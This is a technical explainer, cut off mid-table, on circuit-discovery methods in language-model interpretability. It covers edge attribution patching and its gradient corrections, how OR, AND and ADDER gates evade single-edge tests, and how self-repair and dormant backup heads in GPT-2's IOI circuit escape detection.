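Researchers average the scores over many prompt pairs. An edge might help on some prompts and hurt on others, and then a plain average could be near zero. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *AtP* by taking the absolute value of each pair's score before averaging.

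### From scores to a circuit

Syed and colleagues sort the edges by absolute score and keep the top $k$. With $k = 2$, this keeps A → P and B → Q in the example above. Using the absolute value keeps edges that work against the correct answer as well as those that support it. Unlike ACDC, EAP can therefore keep a negative head's edge to the output when the metric is the logit difference. On IOI, scores averaged +0.311 for edges leaving the negative heads and −0.091 for edges leaving the Name Mover Heads, which matches the heads' opposing roles.

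The top $k$ edges do not always form a connected circuit. Suppose the edge X → Y scores 0.8, but every edge leaving Y scores below the cutoff. The selection then includes X → Y and no route from Y to the output, so the edge has no effect. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, avoid such dead ends by growing the circuit backwards:

1. Start with a circuit that contains only the logits.
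2. List all the edges outside the circuit that lead into one of its nodes.
3. Add the edge with the highest absolute score, along with its sending node.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the circuit has $n$ edges.

Every node in this circuit has a route to the output. Some may have no route from the input, so Hanna and colleagues prune those afterwards. Growing the circuit forwards from the input could instead leave nodes with no route to the output. They suspect that finding the best connected subgraph is NP-hard, which would mean that an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. The greedy search gave more faithful circuits than taking the top $n$ edges.

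Both rules use scores from the full, clean model and, unlike ACDC, never update them as the circuit takes shape.

### Why KL divergence gives every edge a score of zero

Conmy and colleagues had recommended KL divergence for ACDC, but EAP cannot use it. If $a_t$ is the patched model's logit for token $t$, then

$$\frac{\partial D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial a_t} = q(t) - p(t)$$

EAP takes its gradient before patching anything, when $q$ and $p$ are the same distribution. The difference between them is then zero for every token, so backpropagation gives every node a gradient of zero. The true effects of patching are not zero. KL divergence is at its minimum in the unpatched model, so a small change raises it only in proportion to the square of the change, which a first-order estimate cannot capture.

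Syed and colleagues therefore used each task's own metric, such as the logit difference for IOI, so someone has to define a suitable metric for every new behaviour.

### The first tests against ACDC

Syed and colleagues tested EAP on IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, using the same hand-made reference circuits and ROC curves as Conmy and colleagues. EAP had the largest area under the curve on IOI and Greater-Than, but ACDC with KL divergence did better on Docstring. EAP's lead on the first two tasks is less surprising because HISP, another gradient-based method, had already beaten ACDC on them when both methods used task metrics.

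The scores separated the reference circuit from the rest of the model fairly well. On IOI, the scores of edges in the circuit had a standard deviation of 0.140, compared with 0.008 for all other edges. Only six edges outside the circuit had scores beyond ±0.25.

To check the scores against the effects they estimate, Syed and colleagues patched every edge individually on Docstring, which uses a four-layer model. Doing the same in GPT-2 Small would have been too expensive for them. The scores explained only 27% of the variance in the true single-edge effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the line of best fit was

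$$\text{true effect} = 0.531 \times \text{EAP score} - 0.049$$

The main problem with EAP's scores is scatter, since they are far too high for some edges and too low for others. Syed and colleagues took the slope of 0.531 to mean that EAP makes edges look twice as important as they are. On average this is true of edges with a given score, but halving every score would not fix the estimates. The slope equals the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of the true effects divided by that of the scores. An $R^2$ of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, so the true effects must vary about as much as the scores do (0.531 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 1.02). If EAP had doubled every effect, the scores would vary twice as much as the true effects.

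The worst overestimate was for an edge into the key of head 1.4. Patching it raised the logit difference slightly, but EAP predicted a large rise. When Syed and colleagues moved the signal gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, the logit difference rose steeply at first and then flattened, so the initial slope overestimated the total change. Other outliers followed the same pattern, and all involved edges from the embedding. Syed and colleagues suggested that a weighted average of two embeddings is an unusual input for the model.

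They also ran ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept. On Docstring, the combination recovered the reference circuit better than EAP alone, and they recommended running EAP first and then ACDC in future work. ACDC replaces EAP's estimates with real patches, and it needs far fewer of them because EAP has already removed most of the graph. However, ACDC cannot restore an edge that EAP wrongly discarded.

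### How poor estimates can still rank edges well

Selecting a circuit requires only the order of the scores, mainly near the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.05 and an edge has a true effect of 0.30, the edge is included whether EAP estimates its effect at 0.15 or 0.60. Since most edges have effects close to zero, the strongest edges often still rank above them even when their estimates are far off.

Errors are hardest to correct when they push an important edge below the cutoff. Kramár and colleagues point out that false positives are easy to remove, because a researcher can patch the top candidates and discard any that don't matter. Finding a false negative may mean patching everything that scored low. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives an example from IOI in GPT-2. Head 4.11, which belongs to the hand-made IOI circuit, had the seventh-largest true effect of all heads,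 but attribution patching underestimated it by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th.

A single missing edge can also ruin a circuit that otherwise looks right. Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit for IOI that included at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-made circuit had a faithfulness of 0%, while the equivalent circuit for Greater-Than reached 51%. Their clearest case was subject–verb agreement, where the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP underrated the edge from the embedding to the first MLP, which most of the computation depends on. Many of the heads it selected had no input, and its circuits of 100 and 200 edges were empty after pruning. ROC curves based on overlap can miss such failures because they weight every edge equally.

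### Saturation and cancellation

EAP can badly underestimate an edge for two main reasons, which Kramár and colleagues studied in attribution patching of nodes.

Saturation occurs when the clean signal lies on a flat part of a non-linear function and the corrupted signal does not. This is common in attention, because the softmax pushes attention weights towards 0 or 1. When only one key changes, the attention weight is a sigmoid of the query–key score, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Suppose $x$ is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. The attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. But the slope at $x = 6$ is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate is −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02, which is 44 times too small. The estimate can also be too large if the clean signal lies on the steep part. Moving from $x = 0$ to $x = -8$ lowers the weight by 0.5, but the linear estimate is a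 fall of 2, which is impossible for a number between 0 and 1.

The five-node model from the ACDC example has the same problem. The signals into M (0.9 from A, 0.5 from B and 0.4 from the input) add up to 1.8, well above its cap of 1, so a small change to any of them doesn't change M's output. EAP therefore gives all three edges a score of zero, although patching A → M lowers M's output by 0.10.

Cancellation occurs when a signal affects the output by several routes with opposite effects. Suppose a change has an effect of +1.00 on the output directly and −0.90 through a later layer, for a total of +0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate becomes 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues looked for cancellation in neurons that attribution patching had missed in Pythia-12B. For two of the worst cases, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2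 times the total effect, so the other routes cancelled most of it. The median ratio of direct to total effect among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77.

### EAP with integrated gradients

Hanna and colleagues address saturation by measuring the gradient at several points instead of one. They borrowed the idea from integrated gradients, an older technique for finding which parts of an input matter to a network. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the clean and corrupted prompts in different proportions and averages the gradients. If $z$ and $z'$ are the clean and corrupted token embeddings, the score of an edge is

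$$s_{\text{IG}}(u \to v) = (z_u^{\text{corr}} - z_u^{\text{clean}})^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_v} L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

At $k = m$ the input is the clean prompt, so EAP-IG with $m = 1$ is the same as EAP. Hanna and colleagues chose $m = 5$ steps, which takes about five times as long as EAP. Integrated gradients normally needs 20 to 300 steps, but three were enough in their tests.

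EAP-IG can also use KL divergence. The gradient is still zero at the last step, where the input is the clean prompt, but it is nonzero on the blended inputs because the model's output there differs from its clean output.

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching of every edge on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. They rescaled faithfulness so that 1 matches the full model on clean prompts and 0 matches it on corrupted ones:

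$$\frac{F(C) - b'}{F(M) - b'}$$

where $b'$ is the full model's score on the corrupted prompts.

| Task | What the model predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | The name that appears only once | EAP and EAP-IG level off at about 0.6; exact patching exceeds 0.8 |
| Gender-Bias | A pronoun after a stereotyped profession | EAP and EAP-IG both exceed 0.8, but trail exact patching up to 500 edges |
| Greater-Than | A later year | EAP-IG leads EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
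| Capital-Country | The country a capital belongs to | EAP-IG leads EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Subject–verb agreement | A verb that matches the subject | EAP circuits fail completely below 1,000 edges; EAP-IG avoids this |
| Hypernymy | The category of a named thing, such as "gems" for diamonds | At 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL divergence is fully faithful; EAP is halfway there |

EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task, but its scores were not consistently closer to the true single-edge effects. Its scores correlated better with those effects, above 0.8 on every task, but EAP ranked the full set of edges more accurately. EAP-IG was better only at identifying the 50 or so most important edges. Hanna and colleagues concluded that EAP-IG performs better because it scores the few critical edges correctly.

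The five-node model suggests another reason. EAP-IG changes the whole input, so all three signals into M move together. At one-fifth and two-fifths of the way from corrupted to clean, their total is 0.36 and 0.72, which is below the cap, so M responds to changes. At the other three points the total is above the cap and the gradient is zero, so the average gradient is two-fifths of its full value. EAP-IG therefore estimates the effect of A → M on M's output as 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. This is more useful for finding the circuit than EAP's estimate of zero, but it is further from the true effect of 0.10. More steps would not help, since the score approaches 0.50 as $m$ increases. EAP-IG measures how M responds when all its inputs change at once, so it can give nonzero scores to edges that have no effect on their own.

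Integrated gradients converges to the single-edge effect if only one signal moves and everything else stays clean, because the sum of the gradients along the path then equals the change in the metric exactly. But this needs a separate path for every edge, and EAP-IG is fast because it uses one path for all of them.

Hanna and colleagues also tried averaging just two gradients, one from the clean run and one from the fully corrupted run, with no blending. EAP-IG beat this simpler version only on subject–verb agreement. EAP-IG's results are unstable when the prompts or hyperparameters change, according to a 2026 variance analysis by Méloux, Peyrard and Portet, cited by Zhang and Wang.

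### Recomputing attention and dropping layers

Kramár and colleagues proposed a separate fix for each kind of error. Together the two fixes form AtP\*, a method for single nodes rather than edges.

For saturated attention, AtP\* recomputes the softmax exactly and uses a linear estimate only for what comes after it. When the patch replaces a query, the estimate is

$$\left(\text{attn}_{\text{patch}} - \text{attn}_{\text{clean}}\right)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial\, \text{attn}}$$

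where $\text{attn}$ is the vector of attention weights for that query. In the sigmoid example, this replaces the estimated change of −0.02 with the true change of −0.88. A similar formula covers the keys, and the corrections for all queries and keys together take less compute than two forward passes.

For cancellation, AtP\* uses a technique called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $N$ layers, and each time sets the gradient through that layer's contribution to zero. If $\hat{I}_\ell$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked, the final score for a prompt pair is

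$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N} |\hat{I}_\ell|$$

Blocking the layer that carries the opposing route stops it from cancelling the other route. Suppose the node in the cancellation example belongs to a model with 24 layers and its indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the node's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 22 gives 0.01. The final score is (1.00 + 22 × 0.01) ÷ 23 = 0.053, which is about five times the original estimate but still only about half of the true effect. GradDrop takes more computation in deeper models because it needs one backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the implementation reuses intermediate results.

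Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted the forward passes each method needed to find the nodes with the largest true effects, including the passes used to check its candidates. Plain attribution patching beat all the alternatives, which mostly patched groups of nodes, and AtP\* improved on it. The attention fix helped most with queries and keys. GradDrop was less useful on large sets of prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt and averaging over many prompts removes much of it. For sets of prompts, they recommended the attention fix alone for attention nodes and plain attribution patching for neurons.

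Kramár and colleagues also estimate how large a missed effect could be. They patch random subsets of the low-ranked nodes and compare the results for subsets with and without each node. If the nodes do not interact, this gives an unbiased estimate of each node's effect. They discuss how to apply AtP\* to edges, but test it only on nodes.

### Gradient corrections since 2025

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, examined where EAP-IG takes its gradients. For one edge in IOI, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the straight path between the clean and corrupted signals, so many of the sampled points contributed almost nothing. EAP-GP chooses a different path. From its current point $\gamma_j$, it takes a step that brings the model's output $G$ closer to the output for the corrupted signal $x'_u$:

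$$\gamma_{j+1} = \gamma_j - \frac{g_j}{\|g_j\|}, \qquad g_j = \nabla_{\gamma_j} \|G(\gamma_j) - G(x'_u)\|^2$$

The score then averages the metric's gradient over these points, as EAP-IG does over its straight path. Zhang and colleagues report, across six datasets, faithfulness up to 17.7% higher than with earlier gradient methods. The method cannot process all the points in parallel because each step depends on the one before.

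Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the cost of ordinary attribution patching and changes the backward pass instead. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a coefficient $\rho$ from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that traces a network's output back to its inputs by a fixed rule for each type of layer:

$$s_{\text{RelP}}(n) = (z_n^{\text{corr}} - z_n^{\text{clean}})^\top \rho_n$$

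Several of these rules treat the non-linear part of a layer as a constant. Many MLPs use the GELU function, $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Ordinary backpropagation uses the slope of this function, which is almost zero near $x = -0.75$. RelP instead treats $\Phi(x)$ as a constant, so its coefficient at the same point is $\Phi(-0.75) \approx 0.23$. Similar rules treat attention weights and the scaling in normalisation layers as constants.

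On 100 IOI prompts, RelP's scores for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.956 with exact patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. Across eight models, the largest gains were for MLP outputs and the residual stream. These tests also scored nodes rather than edges. If the attention rule were applied unchanged to edges, every edge into a query or key would get a score of zero, because the rule holds attention weights fixed. This would include the edge from head 8.6 to the query of head 9.9, which guides attention in IOI.

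Zhang and Wang went back to the Taylor expansion and added its next term. If $\delta$ is the difference between the corrupted and clean signals, $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, then

$$\text{true effect} = g^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

The first term is the attribution score, and the second accounts for how the gradient changes over $\delta$. Computing $H\delta$ takes one more backward pass and doesn't require the full matrix $H$. For large changes, Zhang and Wang split $\delta$ into $K$ equal steps and apply the formula to each, so the bound on the remaining error shrinks as $1/K^2$. In the sigmoid example, where the true change is −0.88, the linear estimate is −0.02, and adding the second-order term gives −0.10. With five steps, the estimate is −0.92. A single correction is too small here because the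 second derivative is also close to zero at a saturated point.

Zhang and Wang measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of true effects. Unlike EAP-IG, their version of integrated gradients uses a separate path for each attention head.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, 1 step | Second-order, 5 steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
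|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-2 Small, Greater-Than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | not run |

The correction works well on IOI in most models but barely helps with factual recall. In Pythia-410M, a single step doubled the error. Zhang and Wang also found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. This suggests that most of the error arises further downstream, and that fixing one local non-linearity does not remove it.

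The extra computation is harder to justify, because patching a head directly takes one forward pass and involves no approximation. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for the one-step correction and ten for the five-step version. They reduce the computation by correcting only the heads whose second-order term is large relative to the first-order term. On GPT-2 IOI, this kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. Their other recent method, Guided-AP, makes a few exact patches and uses them to learn how attribution patching errs on the rest.

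More accurate scores also do not guarantee better circuits. Zhang and Wang tested GIM, a method by Edin and colleagues that adjusts gradients to try to find faithful circuits. On individual heads, it was less accurate than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons. Zhang and Wang treat accurate scores and faithful circuits as different objectives, so the result does not rule out using GIM to find circuits.

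### A perfect estimate of a single-edge effect

Exact patching of every edge shows what EAP would achieve with no estimation error. In Hanna and colleagues' experiments, it clearly beat both gradient methods on IOI. But on hypernymy, neither of the circuits built from exact scores became as faithful as the one from EAP-IG with KL divergence. So ranking edges separately did not always find the best set, even with exact scores.

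The second-order expansion shows what such scores leave out. If two edges $i$ and $j$ change together, their joint effect is approximately

$$g_i^\top\delta_i + g_j^\top\delta_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta_i^\top H_{ii}\delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta_j^\top H_{jj}\delta_j + \delta_i^\top H_{ij}\delta_j$$

The first four terms estimate the two single-edge effects to second order. The last term is the interaction, which appears only when both edges change. Zhang and Wang leave these cross terms out of their correction because the number of passes needed to measure them grows with the square of the number of components. GPT-2 Small has about 528 million pairs of edges, and interactions can also involve three or more edges.

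In the five-node model, a perfect estimator would score the three edges into M at 0.10, 0 and 0, but patching all three together lowers M's output by 1.00. The other 0.90 comes from interaction among the edges, which even an exact estimate of each edge's individual effect leaves out.

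## Which parts of a circuit can a one-edge test not see?

Single-edge effects leave out interaction, which has a simple definition for any set of edges. If $E(S)$ is the joint effect of patching a set of edges $S$, and $E(e)$ is the single-edge effect of edge $e$, the interaction is

$$I(S) = E(S) - \sum_{e \in S} E(e)$$

For the three edges into M in the five-node model, the interaction is −0.90, measured on M's output. If the interaction were zero for every set of edges in a model, the joint effect of any set would equal the sum of its single-edge effects, and testing one edge at a time would lose no information.

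### Three ways for two edges to combine

Suppose two edges carry signals $x$ and $y$ into the same node. Both signals are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and the node's output is the metric. The node can combine them as an OR, AND or ADDER gate. The OR and AND gates use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative numbers to zero.

| | OR | AND | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
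| Output | $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x-y)$ | $\text{ReLU}(x+y-1)$ | $x+y$ |
| Noising: effect of each edge alone | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Noising: joint effect | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Denoising: effect of each edge alone | 0 → 1, so +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Denoising: joint effect | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Gradient at the clean point | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient at the corrupted point | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An OR gate needs only one input to switch on, so noising one edge changes nothing, and the effect of noising both comes entirely from their interaction. An AND gate needs both inputs, so noising either edge switches it off, but denoising only one has no effect. For an ADDER gate, noising or denoising one edge at a time reveals both edges.

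With two edges, the interaction is $f(1,1) + f(0,0) - f(1,0) - f(0,1)$ for both noising and denoising, where $f$ is the gate's output. The direction of patching only determines whether the single-edge effects reveal the gate.

EAP multiplies each signal's change, −1, by the gradient at the clean point. Both OR inputs get a score of zero, while the AND and ADDER inputs get −1. These scores equal the true single-edge effects, so a more accurate estimate would still give the OR inputs zero.

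ACDC does slightly better on the OR gate because the edges it removes stay patched during later tests. When it patches $x$, the output stays at 1, so it removes that edge. When it then patches $y$ as well, the output falls from 1 to 0, so it keeps that edge. With $n$ inputs, it removes every edge except the last one it tests. It keeps both edges of the AND gate, and both edges of the ADDER gate if their effects exceed the threshold.

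### What EAP-IG does with an OR gate

EAP-IG moves all the inputs together from corrupted to clean. When both signals equal $\alpha$, the OR gate outputs $1-\text{ReLU}(1-2\alpha)$. The gradient for each input is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches ½ and zero after that, so it averages ½ over the path. With $n$ inputs, the gate saturates at $\alpha = 1/n$, and each edge gets a score of $1/n$ in absolute value. These scores add up to the full joint effect of 1.

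The result is less reliable with the five steps that Hanna and colleagues used, at $\alpha$ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Each input scores 0.4 in a two-input gate and 0.2 in a gate with three or four inputs. With five or more inputs, the gate is already saturated at the first step, so every input scores zero. In a real model, the signals may also approach their clean values early in the path, keeping the gate saturated for most of it and shrinking the scores.

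EAP-IG also does not distinguish AND gates from OR gates. The gradient of an $n$-input AND gate is 1 only on the last $1/n$ of the path, so each of its edges scores $1/n$, the same as an OR edge, even though noising any one AND edge removes the whole output. An ADDER edge with the same change in signal scores 1. A cutoff between $1/n$ and 1 would therefore keep the ADDER edge and discard every edge of the AND and OR gates.

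### Testing the methods on small transformers

Conmy and colleagues built the OR gate into a one-layer transformer with two heads and a residual stream of a single number. Both heads output 1 for every input, and the MLP combines their outputs. They used one prompt and patched with zeros.

ACDC found only one of the two heads. HISP found neither, and it included the input node, which plays no part in the computation. Subnetwork Probing found one head, the input node, and the head's key and value inputs, which the researchers could not explain. Conmy and colleagues thought there were many easy fixes for the OR gate, but they thought future work should prioritize real language models, where it is less clear which fixes would help.

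Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, tested all three gates on a similar model. With noising, ACDC and EAP both found all the AND and ADDER inputs, but ACDC found only one OR input and EAP found none. With denoising, both found all the OR and ADDER inputs, but ACDC found only one AND input and EAP found none.

These results match the paper's general claim that noising recovers complete AND and ADDER gates, while denoising recovers complete OR and ADDER gates. The proof goes through the cases in the table above, assuming that each gate feeds the output directly. For ACDC, the proof also takes into account the order in which edges are tested. A denoising run starts with both inputs to an AND gate corrupted. Making the first input clean has no effect, so ACDC excludes that edge from the circuit and leaves the input clean. Making the second input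 clean switches on the gate, so ACDC keeps only the second edge.

### Why a faithful circuit can leave out OR edges

The paper also shows that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every AND edge, every ADDER edge, and only one edge from each OR gate. An AND gate gives no output unless all its edges are present, and each ADDER edge adds to the output. A second edge from an OR gate would make the circuit larger without changing the output.

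One-edge testing is only part of the reason OR edges go missing. Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested Edge Pruning, which uses gradient descent to adjust all edges at once and learn which to keep. It also kept only one OR input, and which one depended on its starting values. Any search that rewards faithfulness and small size favors discarding the other input.

The paper gives a matching result for completeness, which it measures by how badly the model performs once the circuit is removed. The smallest circuit whose removal does the most damage contains every OR and ADDER edge, but only one edge from each AND gate, because removing one AND input already switches off the gate. This definition is weaker than Wang and colleagues' criterion, which compares the circuit with the model after the same parts are removed from both. A circuit can score well on the paper's measure and still lack half of an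 AND gate's input edges.

### Combining noising and denoising

To recover all three gates, Chen, Zhu and colleagues run both tests and add the results. Their version of ACDC adds the change in divergence in the clean run to the change in the corrupted run and compares the sum with the threshold. Their version of EAP adds a gradient from the corrupted run:

$$(z_u^{\text{corr}} - z_u^{\text{clean}})^\top \left(\nabla_{x_v} L^{\text{clean}} + \nabla_{x_v} L^{\text{corr}}\right)$$

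In the example gates, every OR and AND edge now scores −1, and every ADDER edge scores −2. EAP needs one more backward pass to do this.

Combining noising and denoising still misses some joint effects. Suppose three signals reach a node that outputs 1 when at least two of them are present, as in $\text{ReLU}(x+y+z-1) - \text{ReLU}(x+y+z-2)$. Noising one edge leaves two signals, so the output stays at 1, and denoising one edge supplies only one, so the output stays at 0. The gradients at the clean and corrupted inputs are also zero, so the combined EAP score is zero for all three edges. ACDC would remove the first edge it visited and keep the other two. The paper states that its three gates can be combined to represent any circuit, but representing this node that way would require intermediate nodes that the model's graph does not contain.

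The researchers also use the two searches to label edges. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both find it. This works on the example gates with EAP but not with ACDC, because ACDC keeps one edge of the OR gate when noising and both when denoising. The edge found by both searches is then labelled ADDER, even though it belongs to the OR gate. One edge of a two-input AND gate gets the wrong label in the same way.

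The labels also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the denoising circuit is too small, ADDER edges it omits are mislabelled as AND edges. If it is too large, extra ADDER edges are mislabelled as OR edges. Chen, Zhu and colleagues therefore compared circuits with about the same number of edges, which gave acceptable results on their measure of mislabelling.

### Gates in GPT-2 Small

The same team applied the method to IOI, Greater-Than and a task in which GPT-2 Small must choose a reflexive pronoun, as in "Many girls insulted themselves". They compared circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges from ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning. Removing the combined circuits from the model reduced its performance more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising. The difference was largest for EAP, as the gate analysis predicts, since EAP with noising finds no OR edges.

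The combined circuits also varied less between runs. Chen, Zhu and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair differed. For 1,000-edge IOI circuits, pairs of combined circuits differed on fewer edges than pairs of noising circuits, by an average of about 22 edges for ACDC, 5 for EAP and 90 for Edge Pruning.

The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits for ACDC and Edge Pruning, and much more faithful for EAP. Denoising circuits were the least faithful. The researchers acknowledge that similar faithfulness makes it hard to show a practical advantage over existing methods.

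To check the labels on IOI, they removed one or two edges into the same node. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges did considerably more. Removing a single OR edge had little effect, as would removing an irrelevant edge. The evidence for the OR label therefore comes mainly from the denoising run, in which the edge did have an effect.

The labels also fit what was already known about the IOI circuit. Most AND gates joined edges from heads with different functions, such as the heads that detect duplicate tokens and the heads that attend to the previous token, which both feed the induction heads. OR gates nearly always joined edges from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding an S-Inhibition Head. As a group, ADDER gates contributed most to the output.

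### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers of causation have long discussed the same problem. Under a common test, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research has inherited this test along with its weaknesses. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so by this test neither rock caused it to break. This is called overdetermination, and it corresponds to the OR gate.

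In preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed. Mueller places backup heads in this category and considers them easier to find than overdetermined causes, because a researcher can disable the known cause and look for what replaces it, while overdetermination offers no known cause to start from.

In 2024, Mueller cautioned that no one had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination, where each of several causes is enough to produce the same effect, in a large language model. Several causes of one effect usually add up, so each can be detected. The OR edges in GPT-2 Small are evidence that overdetermination occurs, but they were labelled indirectly, so they are weaker evidence than a direct test of every suspected pair would be.

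### Self-repair in trained models

Evidence for preemption is stronger. When researchers disable the Name Mover Heads in IOI, the backup heads account for part of the model's recovery, and the two negative heads account for another part. Wang and colleagues found that both negative heads opposed the correct name less after the intervention, and that head 10.7 began to support it. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), the two negative heads explain 39% of this self-repair.

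McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation between whole layers during factual recall. When they disabled one attention layer, another layer made up for some of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might encourage backups. Most interventions affected only a few later layers.

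Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in ordinary text. They disabled heads one at a time by replacing their outputs with those from unrelated text. For each head, they compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to that logit without passing through later heads or MLPs:

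$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit but disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair in Pythia-1B, tested on a million tokens, and in several other models. The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes it was larger than the head's direct contribution, so the model did better without the head.

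Some of this compensation comes from the final normalisation step rather than from backup heads. This step divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Disabling a head often shortens the stream, so the step amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the number as a rough indication.

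Another part of the repair comes from MLP neurons that normally counteract the head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, disabling the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Small groups of neurons often did much of the repair, but the groups changed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was strongest.

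### Why edge patching hides the backup more than the original

Self-repair experiments usually disable a whole head, which changes its signal to every later node. If ACDC instead patches only the edge from a Name Mover Head to the logits, later backup heads still receive that head's clean output, so they don't compensate. The test therefore measures most of the edge's direct effect, apart from what the final normalisation restores.

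For example, in a small invented model, an input feeds a primary head P and a backup head B. P copies the input and sends it to both the output and B. B computes $\text{ReLU}(\text{input} - 2P)$, so it stays off while P is active. The output is the sum of P and B. On the clean prompt, the input is 1, P is 1 and B is 0. On the corrupted prompt, all three are 0.

| Edge | Effect when noised | Effect when denoised | EAP score |
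|---|---|---|---|
| P → output | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| input → P | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| P → B | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| input → B | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| B → output | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Patching P → output reduces the output to zero because B still receives P's clean signal and stays off. Patching input → P switches off P everywhere, which activates B and leaves the output at 1. Patching input → P alone therefore has no effect, although the behaviour normally depends on that edge. So self-repair can still hide edges further back in the circuit.

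ACDC avoids this error. It starts at the output and removes B → output, then both edges into B, so B can no longer compensate when ACDC tests input → P. It returns the chain from the input through P to the output, which is perfectly faithful. EAP also selects this chain, because the gradient at the clean point does not include the effect of B switching on after a larger change.

All these methods miss B → output. B sends zero on both prompts, so replacing either signal with the other changes nothing. EAP-IG also gives the edge a score of zero, because it multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the two signals. EAP-IG can therefore give a positive score to redundant edges that are active, as in the OR gate, but not to an edge from a fully dormant backup. Adding denoising finds the edge into B but not the edge out of it, so the backup is disconnected from the output in the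 discovered circuit.

### Looking for backups after removing the circuit

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. A dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and effect when disabled, so no score based on these three measurements can separate them. The paper's method, CoAx, measures each head's effect in the intact model and again after disabling a chosen set of primary heads, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows.

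If $E$ is the change in the model's logits, the difference between head $u$'s two effects, with and without the primary set $S$, is

$$E(S \cup \{u\}) - E(S) - E(\{u\})$$

This is the interaction between $u$ and $S$, with $S$ treated as a single unit. Gong and colleagues show that it equals the sum of every interaction linking $u$ to members of $S$, including those among three or more heads. The number of runs needed to measure each of these separately grows exponentially with the size of $S$, while CoAx needs two runs per candidate plus two shared runs.

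On IOI, disabling the three Name Movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29 in their experiment. Meanwhile, the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Disabling the Name Movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Gong and colleagues then tested how well different scores could pick out the eight backups from the 141 heads that were not Name Movers:

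| Score | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.581 |
| Disabling each head alone | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop | 0.665 |
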